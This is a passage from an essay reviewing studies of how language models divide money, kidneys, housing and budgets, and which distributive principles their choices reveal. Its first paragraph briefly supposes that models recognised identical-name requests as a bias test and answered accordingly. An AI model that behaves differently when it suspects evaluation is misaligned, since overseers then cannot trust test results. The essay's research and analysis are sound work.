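Race and gender affected the amounts far less. When the requests were identical apart from the names, most models split the money equally, and the average gap was $36 for race and $25 for gender. When each name came with a different situation, which made the comparison less obvious, the gaps grew to $121 and $102. These are averages of absolute gaps, so chance differences add to them instead of cancelling out. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the identical requests as a test for bias, though equal shares are also the right answer when only the names differ.

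The pattern matches welfare deservingness theory, which Wim van Oorschot and other social scientists developed from surveys of Western publics. The theory holds that people judge welfare claimants on five things: their control over the hardship, their attitude (such as gratitude), their past contributions, whether they belong to the same group as the person judging, and how great their need is. Large models followed the pattern more closely than small ones. Lukk didn't ask people to divide the same money, so the models could be harsher or more lenient than the public. Lukk also warns against treating agreement with public attitudes as a theory of justice, and worries that models punish people for stigmatised problems.

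The benchmark shows much less about need, because requests that competed for the same money always came from the same category. No model had to choose between one person's medical care and another person's rent.

Lukk also varied the instructions on a subset of the requests. Under the standard prompt, which told the models to go by "funding priority", the median gap between structural and self-caused need was $165. This is not comparable with the $469 above, which is an average from requests that differed only in the explanation. The gap rose to $280 with the prompt for need and to $381 with the one for merit. But the prompt that Lukk labels "need" told the models to consider who "would benefit most from receiving the funds", which is closer to a utilitarian criterion. A desperate claimant may gain little from a grant that is too small to prevent eviction.

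Asking about benefit widened the gap, which is odd because $2,000 pays off the same amount of rent whoever was at fault. The models' answers may reflect an assumption that people who cause their own problems will end up in the same position again. The bonus for redemption rose even more sharply under this wording, from $100 to $433, which would fit that explanation.

### One kidney and two patients

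Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, designed a test that separates blame from expected benefit. They adapted an earlier study of how people choose between two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A never harmed their health. Patient B smoked, drank heavily or took drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure, but has since stopped. B's doctor thinks a relapse is unlikely and expects B to recover as well and live as long as A. The kidney can go to A, to B, or to one of them at random.

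Of the people in the earlier study, 67.6% gave the kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and the rest left it to chance. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models left it to chance in 82.6% of trials. Reasoning models gave the kidney to A in 9.4% of trials, and the others did so in 24.7%.

When asked, the models did assign blame, rating B's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated deciding on the basis of that behaviour as unfair, at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

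The models were also much more willing than people to excuse a patient who had no easy access to information about the risks. They rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.1 out of 7 when B had known the risks, but at 2.1 when B had no such access. People's ratings barely changed. This explains only part of the difference between the models and people in who got the kidney. When B had known the risks, the models held B about as responsible as people did, but still gave the kidney to A in only 24.2% of trials.

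Most of the pattern held when the test changed. Models also preferred a random choice for lung cancer treatment and hip replacements, and rewording the option as "flip a coin" made little difference. However, the share of random choices fell to 64% when each question came in a separate conversation, so earlier answers seem to have reinforced this preference. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time.

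Hosseini and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of five configurations. When a model rated B as highly responsible but still chose at random, it nearly always acknowledged that responsibility but set it aside on grounds of fairness. The researchers sorted these explanations by keyword search, so the proportion is approximate. The reasons a model writes down also may not be what produced its answer.

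### Luck, disapproval and equal chances

Neither luck egalitarianism nor a rule of equal shares explains both sets of results:

| Comparison | What most models did | Luck egalitarianism | Equal shares or equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accident or neglected repair | Gave more after the accident | Fits | Conflicts |
| Neglected repair or drink-driving | Gave less to the drink-driver | Doubtful | Conflicts |
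| Drink-driver with or without counselling | Gave more to the one in counselling | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Same request under different names | Split the money equally | Fits | Fits |
| Patient A or patient B | Chose at random | Conflicts | Fits |

Luck egalitarians would help the accident victim before the person who neglected the car. They have less reason to put the drink-driver last, because the person who neglected the car also made a choice, and a driver addicted to alcohol may have chosen less freely. They also have no reason to give the driver more for being in counselling, which can't change how the hardship came about. Yet judging by the averages, a drink-driver in counselling received about $100 more than someone who had only put off a repair, although Grok's unusually large bonus may explain that difference. These gaps seem to reflect moral approval and disapproval, or guesses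 about who will use the money well, more than luck egalitarianism.

In the kidney test, the models judged B much as a luck egalitarian would, since they blamed B less for risks that B couldn't have known about. But their choices followed a different rule, which was to give A and B an equal chance. An equal chance is the closest thing to an equal share when a good is indivisible, and Diamond recommended it in his objection to Harsanyi. Choosing at random is weak evidence of egalitarianism on its own. If A and B have equal prospects, the outcome is equally good by the utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin formulas whoever gets the kidney, so followers of any of these rules might toss a coin. The unfairness ratings are better evidence, because someone who was only breaking a tie wouldn't object to giving the kidney to A.

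A difference in expected benefit seems the most likely reason that blame mattered for the rent and not for the kidney. The kidney case ruled out any such difference and explicitly offered a random choice, while FairFund-Bench did neither. The FairFund-Bench prompt also included a sample answer with five unequal amounts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same models split the money equally when only names differed. Lukk also turned off or limited reasoning where possible, but most models in the kidney test ignored blame even without reasoning. A researcher could test the benefit explanation by telling the models that every claimant will use the money equally well.

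### When the patients differ in other ways

In an earlier study, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) asked older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to choose between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependants. People often chose to flip a coin instead, but the models rarely did, even when the option was reworded as "Both patients deserve the kidney".

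When the patients differed only in how much they drank, these models mostly chose the lighter drinker. The descriptions never said that the heavier drinker would recover just as well, so the models may have been choosing the patient who seemed likely to benefit more. The later study removed that reason for favoring the lighter drinker, and the preference largely disappeared. Most of the models had also changed by then, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

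In disputed cases, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life that a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. This is the clearest utilitarian leaning in any of these studies. But some models used a cruder method, ranking the factors in a fixed order instead of weighing them against each other. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking. People usually chose the younger patient too, but made exceptions when that patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who rarely drank. A fixed order allows no trade-offs, which would be a serious fault in an adviser that has to balance a budget.

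Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 58% to 77%. The models also learned to express indecision by flipping a coin, but they did so mostly in cases where the people had made a decision.

### What counted as equality in rare-disease care

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 short cases, each ending in a choice between two medically defensible options. Each option served one of four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's decisions, improving the patient's health, avoiding harm, or sharing scarce resources fairly ("justice"). The models saw only the case and answered A or B. Every model favored justice most, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was available.

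The researchers divided justice into need, equity, equality and overall benefit. Equality made up the largest part of the justice choices, and they conclude that models favour equal distribution over need. This is hard to accept because their equality category concerns whether a very expensive treatment, costing for example $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of the budget. An egalitarian might refuse to fund it, but a utilitarian or a prioritarian would probably refuse too if the same money would treat 200 equally sick people at $10,000 each. The models' choices may therefore reflect the concern for efficiency that Shi and colleagues called utilitarian more than a belief in equal shares.

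The cases also set justice against the patient's wishes or health, not need against equality. How often the models chose need-based justice depends partly on how often the cases offered it. No doctors or patients judged the same cases, so we can't tell whether 70% is too high.

Zhao and colleagues found that, in three GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when the decision-maker was an individual as when it was a committee. They interpret this as a bias towards authority. However, the type of dilemma could explain much of the effect, because nearly all the cases involving justice had a committee as the decision-maker, and justice was the consideration most likely to outweigh the patient's wishes.

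### Need and benefit in homelessness services

Homelessness services are closer to economic policy because public agencies ration housing under official rules. In the United States, these rules usually put the most vulnerable households first, whereas medical triage often favours the patients who would improve most. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on data from St. Louis. The models had to choose which of two households should get long-term transitional housing with support, and were told that the other would get emergency shelter.

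In a simulated task, the models chose between pairs of households much as members of the public did. But when they ranked real households, their rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models and disagreed with the official vulnerability scores. The models also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those scores, which were not very good predictors themselves.

In the study, a choice is "outcome-oriented" if it favours the household with the lower risk of becoming homeless again, but that household may not benefit more from the housing. Suppose transitional housing would cut the Lopez family's risk from 60% to 40% and the Miller family's from 20% to 15%. The Lopez family is more vulnerable and also gains more, so a prioritarian and a utilitarian would both choose it. Under the study's definitions, however, that choice would be vulnerability-oriented, and choosing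 the Millers would be outcome-oriented.

Caseworkers face a similar confusion. *Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), points out that policies often require caseworkers to put the most vulnerable first, but they are evaluated on outcomes, which favours helping whoever would benefit most. A model trained on their decisions would learn some mixture of the two principles.

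The follow-up mainly tests whether a model's choices are consistent enough to form a ranking. A model might put household X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. The researchers count these circles and calculate:

Consistency = 1 − (number of circles / largest possible number of circles)

A social welfare function can't rank outcomes in a circle, because it gives each outcome a single number. A model that often produces circular rankings is therefore not applying any such function, even if its explanations mention need. Of the three model families tested, Llama produced the fewest circular rankings, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs. Pokharel and colleagues recommend checking for both circularity and stability, and note that neither check would catch a model whose bias is perfectly consistent.

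### From patients and appeals to budgets

The results on blame apply most directly to rules for benefits. In another of Lukk's rent cases, claimants were laid off, quit hoping to find something better, or lost their job through drinking. Unemployment systems draw the same distinctions when they decide whose payments to cut. A model advising on those rules could respond to blame in the same way, and the description of claimants in a ministry's briefing might sway its recommendation. Officials could test for this by submitting the same proposal several times and changing only the reason people are out of work.

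Responsibility also matters in economic policy because policies can change how people behave, an effect these tests leave out. If a government pays full benefits to people who quit their jobs, more people may quit, and an adviser has to forecast that even if it blames nobody. A decision about one kidney or one crowdfunding appeal doesn't change what other people do later in this way. A model that ignores past behaviour in the kidney case might therefore still recommend conditions on unemployment benefits without contradicting itself.

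The results have little bearing on income tax. A tax model normally contains income bands and household types, but no information about why anyone is poor. Random choice also has no obvious counterpart in tax policy, because a government can divide money instead of holding a lottery. The language models preferred equal chances in the kidney case, where both patients needed the transplant equally. This doesn't show that they would give equal cash payments to rich and poor households, whose needs differ.

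Need is the least tested of the three considerations, although it matters most to the choice between utilitarian and prioritarian advice. The kidney and crowdfunding studies mostly held need constant, and the models' rankings were unstable in the homelessness study, where it varied. A direct test would measure how much benefit a model would give up to help someone who is worse off. For example, a policy could raise one person's wellbeing from 20 to 21 or another's from 80 to 82. A utilitarian would help the person at 80, while a prioritarian with a γ above about 0.5 would help the person at 20. A researcher could estimate a model's γ by varying the size of the gains, then check whether it stays the same when the people are described as taxpayers and pensioners.

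## How language models rank economic policies and budgets

Ministers usually compare policies that their officials have described by expected effects on growth, jobs, prices, public debt and sometimes inequality. They rarely choose between two named people. When a language model recommends one policy over another, its choice depends on how much weight it gives each effect and on which effects it predicts. Some studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these two factors separately and others measured them together, which affects what each study can show about a model's distributive principle.

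### Scoring forecasts for an imaginary country

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) uses a conjoint experiment, a method borrowed from political science. Respondents judge many descriptions that differ in several features at once, and a regression estimates how much each feature affects their judgement.

Chupilkin, an economist at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, told GPT-4o mini that it was a minister or central bank governor of "Country X". It had to decide whether to adopt one of five policies: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate change, trade liberalisation, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. Each policy came with staff forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast had a better and a worse version, which makes 128 combinations per policy and 640 in all. The model scored every combination 100 times, from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt), without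 giving reasons.

| Outcome | Better forecast | Worse forecast | Effect of the worse forecast on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Near 5% | Higher | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution fall | Emissions and pollution rise | −14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini falls by 2 points | Gini rises by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial stability | System stays stable | Bank stress becomes more likely | −12.7 |
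| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.0 |
| Inflation | Near 2% | 5% | −7.1 |
| Growth | 2 points above baseline | 0.5 points above baseline | −2.9 |

Chupilkin concluded that the model leans left of centre. But the effects in the last column depend on the gaps between the values compared, which the experimenter chose. The two inequality forecasts are four Gini points apart (a point is 0.01), which is a large gap over two years. The growth forecasts are 1.5 percentage points apart. With a Gini gap of one point, inequality would probably have looked much less important.

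The steps also differ in that growth beats the baseline in both forecasts, whereas inequality either improves or gets worse. A model that responded mainly to whether an outcome was improving would produce this pattern even if it gave growth a lot of weight.

A rough calculation can test whether a utilitarian could have given these scores. Suppose the Gini coefficient would be 0.31 without the policy, so the two forecasts are 0.29 and 0.33, and that incomes follow the lognormal curve economists often assume. A utilitarian would then value the lower Gini about as much as raising everyone's income by 4.3% times η, the income elasticity. The better growth forecast raises income by about 3% over two years. If η is 1.3, the lower Gini is worth about 1.9 times as much as the higher growth. In GPT-4o mini's scores the ratio is 4.9, which would require an η of about 3.3, more than double the top of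 the British discount-rate review's plausible range. So either the model gave extra weight to equality or to the worse off, or it was responding to good and bad news.

The growth result looks fragile because it changed between the paper's two versions. In July 2025, Chupilkin reported that growth was the least important factor in most scenarios, but the abstract of the December revision lists high growth among the models' strong preferences, alongside low unemployment and low inequality. The revision also added tests that varied the numbers, and these revealed loss aversion, meaning that the models reacted more strongly to a deterioration than to an equal improvement. In both versions, the models preferred low inequality and gave less weight to low inflation and low public debt. The five-to-one ratio between inequality and growth, however, may not be a fixed feature of these models.

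Chupilkin also gave the stimulus scenario to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models, and called the results remarkably consistent. All five models reacted most to unemployment. However, high unemployment lowered the score by 42 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and high inequality by only 10, while the figures for Gemini were 23 and 17. These two models could easily disagree about a policy that would create jobs but widen the income gap.

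The scores also depended on the assigned role. High inflation lowered the score by about 13 points when GPT-4o mini was given the role of central bank governor and by 5 to 6 points when it was given the role of minister. This difference is sensible, since central banks exist partly to control inflation, but it means the scores reflect how the model interprets the job as well as how it rates outcomes.

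The order of a model's preferences may also be more reliable than their strength. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option within the list or adding a plainly worse third option could change how strongly they favoured one investment over another. The study tested choices about risk rather than distribution, but if policy scores behave the same way, the finding that GPT-4o mini prefers less inequality is more reliable than the figure of 14.3.

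### Dividing a social budget

Chupilkin's prompts supplied the forecasts, but Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán supplied none in their April 2026 experiment, so the models had to guess what money for housing or pensions would achieve. The experiment produced 48 proposed budgets, six from each of four models for each of two countries. On average, the models gave pensions about 15% of the budget, compared with 40% to 45% in real budgets. They also gave housing 8.7% of the Spanish budget, compared with about 2% in reality, and gave employment about twice its real share.

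The researchers suggest that the models reflect public debate more than fiscal reality, since housing shortages and youth unemployment get far more attention than pension commitments. They had predicted the opposite for housing, so the result doesn't simply reflect their expectations. But the test itself could have produced much of the pattern.

The prompt for Spain mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28%, and the prompt for Germany mentioned housing shortages in large cities. Models arguably should spend more on problems named in the prompt. Because both prompts mentioned housing, comparing the two countries can't show how much those mentions affected the budgets. The mentions also can't be the whole explanation, because both prompts mentioned ageing and the Spanish one mentioned underfunded long-term care, yet pension allocations were still low.

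The layout of the budget may matter more. The twelve areas contained 72 lines, with seven each for housing and employment and five for pensions and older people. An even split across the lines would have given housing and employment 9.7% each and pensions 6.9%. GPT-4o, which spread its money most evenly, gave pensions 7.9%. The models' average share for housing was slightly below an even split, so on this comparison they didn't favour it.

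The spending categories don't match the reference either. The real shares cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing. The models also had to allocate money to education, justice, the environment and migration, among other things, but their total corresponds to social spending without schools, so money for schools had to come out of pensions or health. Comparing only the five areas in both lists is fairer. For the models, the table below uses the averages the researchers report, or the Spanish figures where they report the countries separately. For the reference, it uses the midpoint of each range.

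| Area | Models, share of whole budget | Reference, share of whole budget | Models, share of the five areas | Reference, share of the five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The apparent neglect of health and families disappears. Pensions are still low, but by a factor of about two instead of nearly three, while housing and employment stand out even more. The categories match only approximately, because the models' budgets have no separate area for disability spending.

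Even a well-measured gap between the models' budgets and real ones wouldn't show that the models were wrong, because real budgets reflect pension promises and the voting power of older people. If applied literally, the models' average would cut Spanish pensions by more than $100 billion a year, and many people would call that unjust no matter how the money was spent. But a prioritarian designing a welfare state from scratch might also give comfortable pensioners less and homeless people more.

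Some of the budgets were also unstable. Claude's six budgets for Spain put pensions between 24% and 26%, but DeepSeek's put health between 7% and 24%. An official who asked DeepSeek only once would not know that the next answer might double or halve the health budget.

The statistical results also look stronger than they should. For one comparison of pensions, the researchers report a Mann–Whitney statistic of 555, although the maximum for two groups of six is 36. They seem to have counted each budget line as a separate observation, even though the lines in one budget depend on each other. The largest differences, such as the one between Claude's 25.6% for Spanish pensions and GPT-4o's 7.9%, are clear without a test.

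### The same principle with different forecasts

A low score or a small budget line for a policy doesn't show whether the model rates the expected result poorly or predicts a different one. This distinction is important for a minimum wage, for example.

Suppose 100 low-paid workers each have a wellbeing of 36, and 100 better-off customers and shareholders each have a wellbeing of 81. A higher minimum wage would raise workers who keep their jobs to 39, while any who lose their jobs would fall to 16. Each of the better-off people would lose one point through higher prices or lower profits.

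Two utilitarian advisers accept the same wellbeing scores but disagree about the higher wage because they predict different job losses. The first expects two of the 100 workers to lose their jobs. The other 98 would gain 294 points in total, the two would lose 40 and the better-off people would lose 100. Total wellbeing would rise by 154, so this adviser supports the higher wage. The second expects 12 workers to lose their jobs. The remaining 88 would gain 264 points, the 12 would lose 240 and the better-off people would again lose 100. The total would fall by 76, so this adviser opposes the higher wage.

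| Rule | If 2 workers lose their jobs | If 12 workers lose their jobs | Most job losses the rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Supports | Opposes | 8 |
| Prioritarian, γ of 0.5 | Supports | Opposes | 8 |
| Prioritarian, γ of 2 | Supports | Opposes | 5 |
| Maximin | Opposes | Opposes | 0 |

The utilitarian and both prioritarians agree with one another under either forecast, and would disagree here only if they used different forecasts. Knowing only that a model supports the higher wage therefore tells an observer little about which of these three rules it follows. The maximin adviser opposes the policy even on the optimistic forecast, because the people who lose their jobs become the worst off. Someone who measured concern for the poor by support for a minimum wage would wrongly conclude that this adviser gives the poor little weight, when its rule puts the worst off first.

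A model can therefore make biased forecasts without having an unusual distributive principle. A user who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether they disagree with the model's forecast or its principle.

### Which way the models' forecasts lean

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested language models' forecasts rather than their recommendations. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each stating whether one thing raised, lowered or had no clear effect on another. For each finding, four language models judged what result a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications and accepted more than 93%.

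The researchers gave 20 models a description of each setting and asked for the direction of the effect. In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched either the interventionist or the market expectation. The models were right 70.3% of the time when it matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it matched the market one. The gap was about 20 percentage points for health care and 15 for welfare and redistribution, but only one point for trade. Seventeen of the models were more accurate when the result matched the interventionist expectation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when it matched the market one.

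A 15-point gap on welfare is a particular problem for an adviser on distribution. If a model expects benefits to work better than they do, it will recommend them more often than its own principle warrants, and so appear more egalitarian or prioritarian than it is.

Some of the gap could arise without any ideology, however. The published results matched the interventionist expectation 58% of the time, and the models' predictions had nearly the same balance. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the interventionist one 58% of the time on the rest would score about 79% on the interventionist cases and 71% on the market ones, a gap of nearly 8 points. Lee and colleagues found that a gap of 9.5 points remained after they matched the two sides for difficulty, but matching doesn't stop a model from guessing the more common answer.

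Such a model would be repeating a pattern in published research, which might exist because intervention often works or because journals prefer certain results. Lee and colleagues accept that selective publication may contribute. They also found the gap in two Qwen models before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the text a model learns from is one likely source. The gap grew after that training, which suggests that later training can strengthen the effect.

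*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares language models with professional economists. Since 2011, the University of Chicago's Clark Center has asked panels of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy. Gürdal and Torul put 885 of these statements to 15 models. The share of statements on which a model gave the economists' most common answer ranged from 45% for Grok 4.1 to 65% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The models did worse on questions that divided the economists, which are often the questions on which a government most wants advice.

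The statements mix forecasts with values. In 2013 the panel considered whether a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and whether it would be a desirable policy. An economist can answer the first question from evidence alone, but the second also requires weighing the workers who gain against those who lose. A match rate that combines both types of question can't show whether a model's answers match the economists' forecasts, their values or neither.

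The study's results on ideology are mixed. When economists disagreed about a statement, 10 of the 15 models voted slightly more often with economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, than with those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But when Gürdal and Torul analysed the models' short explanations, 14 of the 15 were closer to the views of Daron Acemoglu of MIT than to those of John Cochrane of Hoover, on statements where the two would disagree.

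The votes are better evidence than the explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the imitations of Acemoglu and Cochrane used in this comparison. Claude also wrote the sample arguments, and a program placed each explanation by its similarity to them. Even the votes differed by only a few percentage points, so it would be premature to call the models left-wing or right-wing on this evidence.

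Two models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, while two economists did so 39% of the time. Part of this gap comes from how they used the answer scale, because the models almost never chose "strongly agree" and the economists chose it 13% of the time. But the gap was just as large on the most divisive statements, at 61% and 31%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Asking three chatbots whether a tax reform will raise employment is therefore a much weaker check than asking three economists, and the chatbots' confidence doesn't help much. The models rated their own certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the economists, and Grok 4.1 was among the most confident despite matching the economists least often.

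### What a policy choice can show about a principle

We can infer fairly firmly from Chupilkin's experiment that the models weren't simply adding up money, because they scored a policy lower if it raised inequality when the forecasts for growth and everything else were the same. This result is consistent with most of the principles, since utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians all have reasons to prefer a more equal distribution of the same income. The models' treatment of unemployment is even weaker evidence of which principle they apply, because unemployment does great harm to people who are often badly off already, and all these views count that against a policy.

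The Gini coefficient can't distinguish egalitarianism from prioritarianism. It can fall by two points because the poorest households gain or because the richest lose, and Chupilkin's prompts didn't specify which. Giving both policies credit, even when the second helped nobody, would suggest that a model was egalitarian, since a prioritarian would give credit only for the first. The budget study is even weaker evidence of a distributive principle because it never described who would receive the money. It shows that models respond to how officials divide a budget into lines, or to the problems in the briefing, and perhaps that they give less weight than governments do to keeping old promises.

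An official can separate a model's forecasts from its values in a particular case by asking for a recommendation twice. The official first asks the model to predict the effects of a higher minimum wage and make a recommendation, then asks again, telling it to assume the opposite forecast. If the recommendation flips, it depended on the model's forecast, which the official can compare with the evidence. If it stays the same under a wide range of forecasts, the model is either following a rule such as maximin or repeating a fixed answer about minimum wages. Removing the policy's name and supplying wellbeing scores for each group would help show which.

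Developers may be able to set a model's γ through training. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. They didn't test the method on γ.

These findings also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o mini, the main subject of Chupilkin's first version, is long outdated, and even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, among the newest models that Lee and colleagues tested, have successors. The more recent models in their data leaned less towards interventionist forecasts, so results from 2025 may overstate the lean of a model released in late 2026. The design of a test can matter as much as its date. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, re-examined a Washington Post audit and found that the reported effect disappeared under conditions it describes as fairer, though ChatGPT still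 leaned slightly left. That dispute was about politics in general, and a model that presents both sides of an argument about abortion or immigration might still overestimate the effects of a housing subsidy.

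## Advising when principles disagree

The philosopher Robert Nozick would have refused to choose from the table of five options, because wellbeing scores don't show how people came by what they have. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. People become entitled to something by taking it from nature without wronging anyone, by buying it or receiving it as a gift from its owner, or by recovering it after an injustice. Group D's score of 100 under Growth might come from honest trade or from fraud, and which it was would matter more to Nozick than the gap between that score and group A's 9.

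Nozick's best-known example starts from any distribution the reader likes. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The fans paid willingly, but the original distribution is gone, and a government can restore it only by banning such payments or taxing them away. Critics reply that the fans agreed to the price of a ticket, not to the power that a fortune gives its owner, and that their children agreed to neither. No real country has the history of just acquisition and transfer that Nozick's view requires, since much property passed through conquest, slavery or theft. He accepted that such wrongs call for redress, and even considered maximin as a rough rule for providing it.

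Desert theorists want people to receive what they deserve, for example for their effort or contribution. In 2010 the economist Gregory Mankiw defended a version in which people's incomes should match what they contribute to the economy. A desert theorist could prefer Growth to Targeted if group D does the most valuable work, and reject Growth if group D mostly inherited its money. But market pay is an unreliable guide to desert. A coal miner's wage may fall because gas gets cheaper, even if the miner works as hard as before.

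To apply either view, an adviser would have to report facts beyond wellbeing scores, such as who would pay more tax than today and how much of each group's income comes from wages, inheritance or monopoly profits. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that reinforcement learning suits theories such as utilitarianism, because both involve maximising something. It is less clear how to train an automated planner to respect rights, as Nozick's view requires, which rule out certain acts even when those acts would do more good overall.

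Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, whichever moral theory is true. An adviser that takes this approach can choose from several procedures.

### Removing options that almost everyone rejects

The simplest procedure is the Pareto test, which rules out Equal because every group does better under Targeted. Only someone who judges policies solely by the Gini coefficient would object.

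The Pareto test can't rank any of the other four options against each other. A stronger test lines up the scores in each option from lowest to highest and keeps a running total:

| Option | Lowest score | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 9 | 45 | 126 | 226 |
| Targeted | 36 | 72 | 136 | 217 |
| Threshold | 16 | 65 | 114 | 178 |
| Worst-off first | 39 | 78 | 117 | 166 |

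Targeted is ahead of Threshold in every column. In 1983 the economist Anthony Shorrocks proved that an option with such a lead ranks at least as high as the other under every rule that favours gains to anyone and never ranks a distribution lower after a Pigou–Dalton transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one. These rules include the utilitarian sum, maximin and the prioritarian formula at every γ, which is why no value of γ ever led to Threshold. Someone who wants to maximise the number of people with enough will still object, so the adviser should drop Threshold only if nobody involved holds that view. No other option trails another in every column, so dropping Threshold leaves Growth, Targeted and Worst-off first.

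### Showing what each choice would cost

Sometimes the remaining disagreement makes no practical difference. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, call an allocation problem degenerate if the same allocation is best under every ethical framework being considered. An adviser can then recommend that allocation without choosing between the frameworks.

Otherwise it can carry out a sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see whether the recommendation changes. For the prioritarian formula, it would report the values of γ at which its advice switches, about 0.21 and 6.85. It can also show how much each rule would give up if the government picked something other than that rule's favourite:

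| Rule | Its favourite | Cost of picking Targeted | Cost of picking Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Growth | 9 points out of 226 | None |
| Sum of square roots (γ of 0.5) | Targeted | None | 1 out of 29 |
| Headcount at 40 | Threshold | 1 group out of 3 | 1 group out of 3 |
| Maximin | Worst-off first | 3 points out of 39 | 30 points out of 39 |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | Equal | 0.19 higher | 0.35 higher |

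A minister can see from this table that Targeted falls only slightly short of the best option by utilitarian standards, while Growth does very badly by maximin. The table doesn't show whether 9 points of total wellbeing matter more than 3 points for the worst-off group, so the minister still has to judge that.

An adviser that varied every forecast, elasticity and priority parameter could find some combination to support almost any policy, which would make the analysis useless. It should concentrate on changes within a plausible range and explain where the range came from, as the British review of discount rates did for η.

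### Weighing theories by how likely they are

Some philosophers treat disagreement about principles as a kind of uncertainty. An adviser can give each theory a probability of being right, as it would for competing forecasts, and use those probabilities to decide what to do.

The AI could act on the most likely theory. If it gives utilitarianism a probability of 40% and prioritarianism 60%, it recommends Targeted. But if it counts the prioritarian formulas with a γ of 0.5, 1 and 2 as separate theories with 20% each, utilitarianism becomes the most likely and the advice switches to Growth. All three prioritarian formulas favour Targeted, so the advice changes only because the theories are grouped differently. The method also ignores how much is at stake. A theory with a probability of 51% would always prevail, even if the options were almost equally good under that theory and its choice was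 catastrophic under every other.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a theory, and the adviser averages it over the theories:

Expected choiceworthiness = p₁ × C₁ + p₂ × C₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first theory is right and C₁ is the score it gives the option. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for theories whose scores are comparable. The approach is difficult to apply because theories don't share a common scale.

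Suppose the adviser gives the utilitarian sum a probability of 80% and maximin 20%. Growth scores 0.8 × 226 + 0.2 × 9, or 182.6, and Targeted scores 180.8, so the adviser recommends Growth. If the adviser uses average utility instead of the total, the utilitarian ranking stays the same, but Growth scores 0.8 × 56.5 + 0.2 × 9, or 47.0, and Targeted scores 50.6. The adviser now recommends Targeted only because the units changed.

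One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Targeted then wins by 0.92 to 0.80. But the scale now depends on which options are listed, and trivial differences under one theory can count as much as huge differences under another. Without any rescaling, a theory with extreme scores can outweigh all the others. If the adviser gave a 1% probability to a view on which every forced transfer is a million times worse than anything else, that view would determine its advice on every tax question.

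Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a moral parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. This works best for a whole budget, because delegates can trade. For example, those who follow maximin might give way on railways in return for higher disability benefits. If each of the five rules above has one delegate and they vote on each pair of options, Targeted beats Growth by 3 to 1, with the headcount delegate indifferent. It also beats Threshold and Equal by 4 to 1 each, and Worst-off first by 3 to 2.

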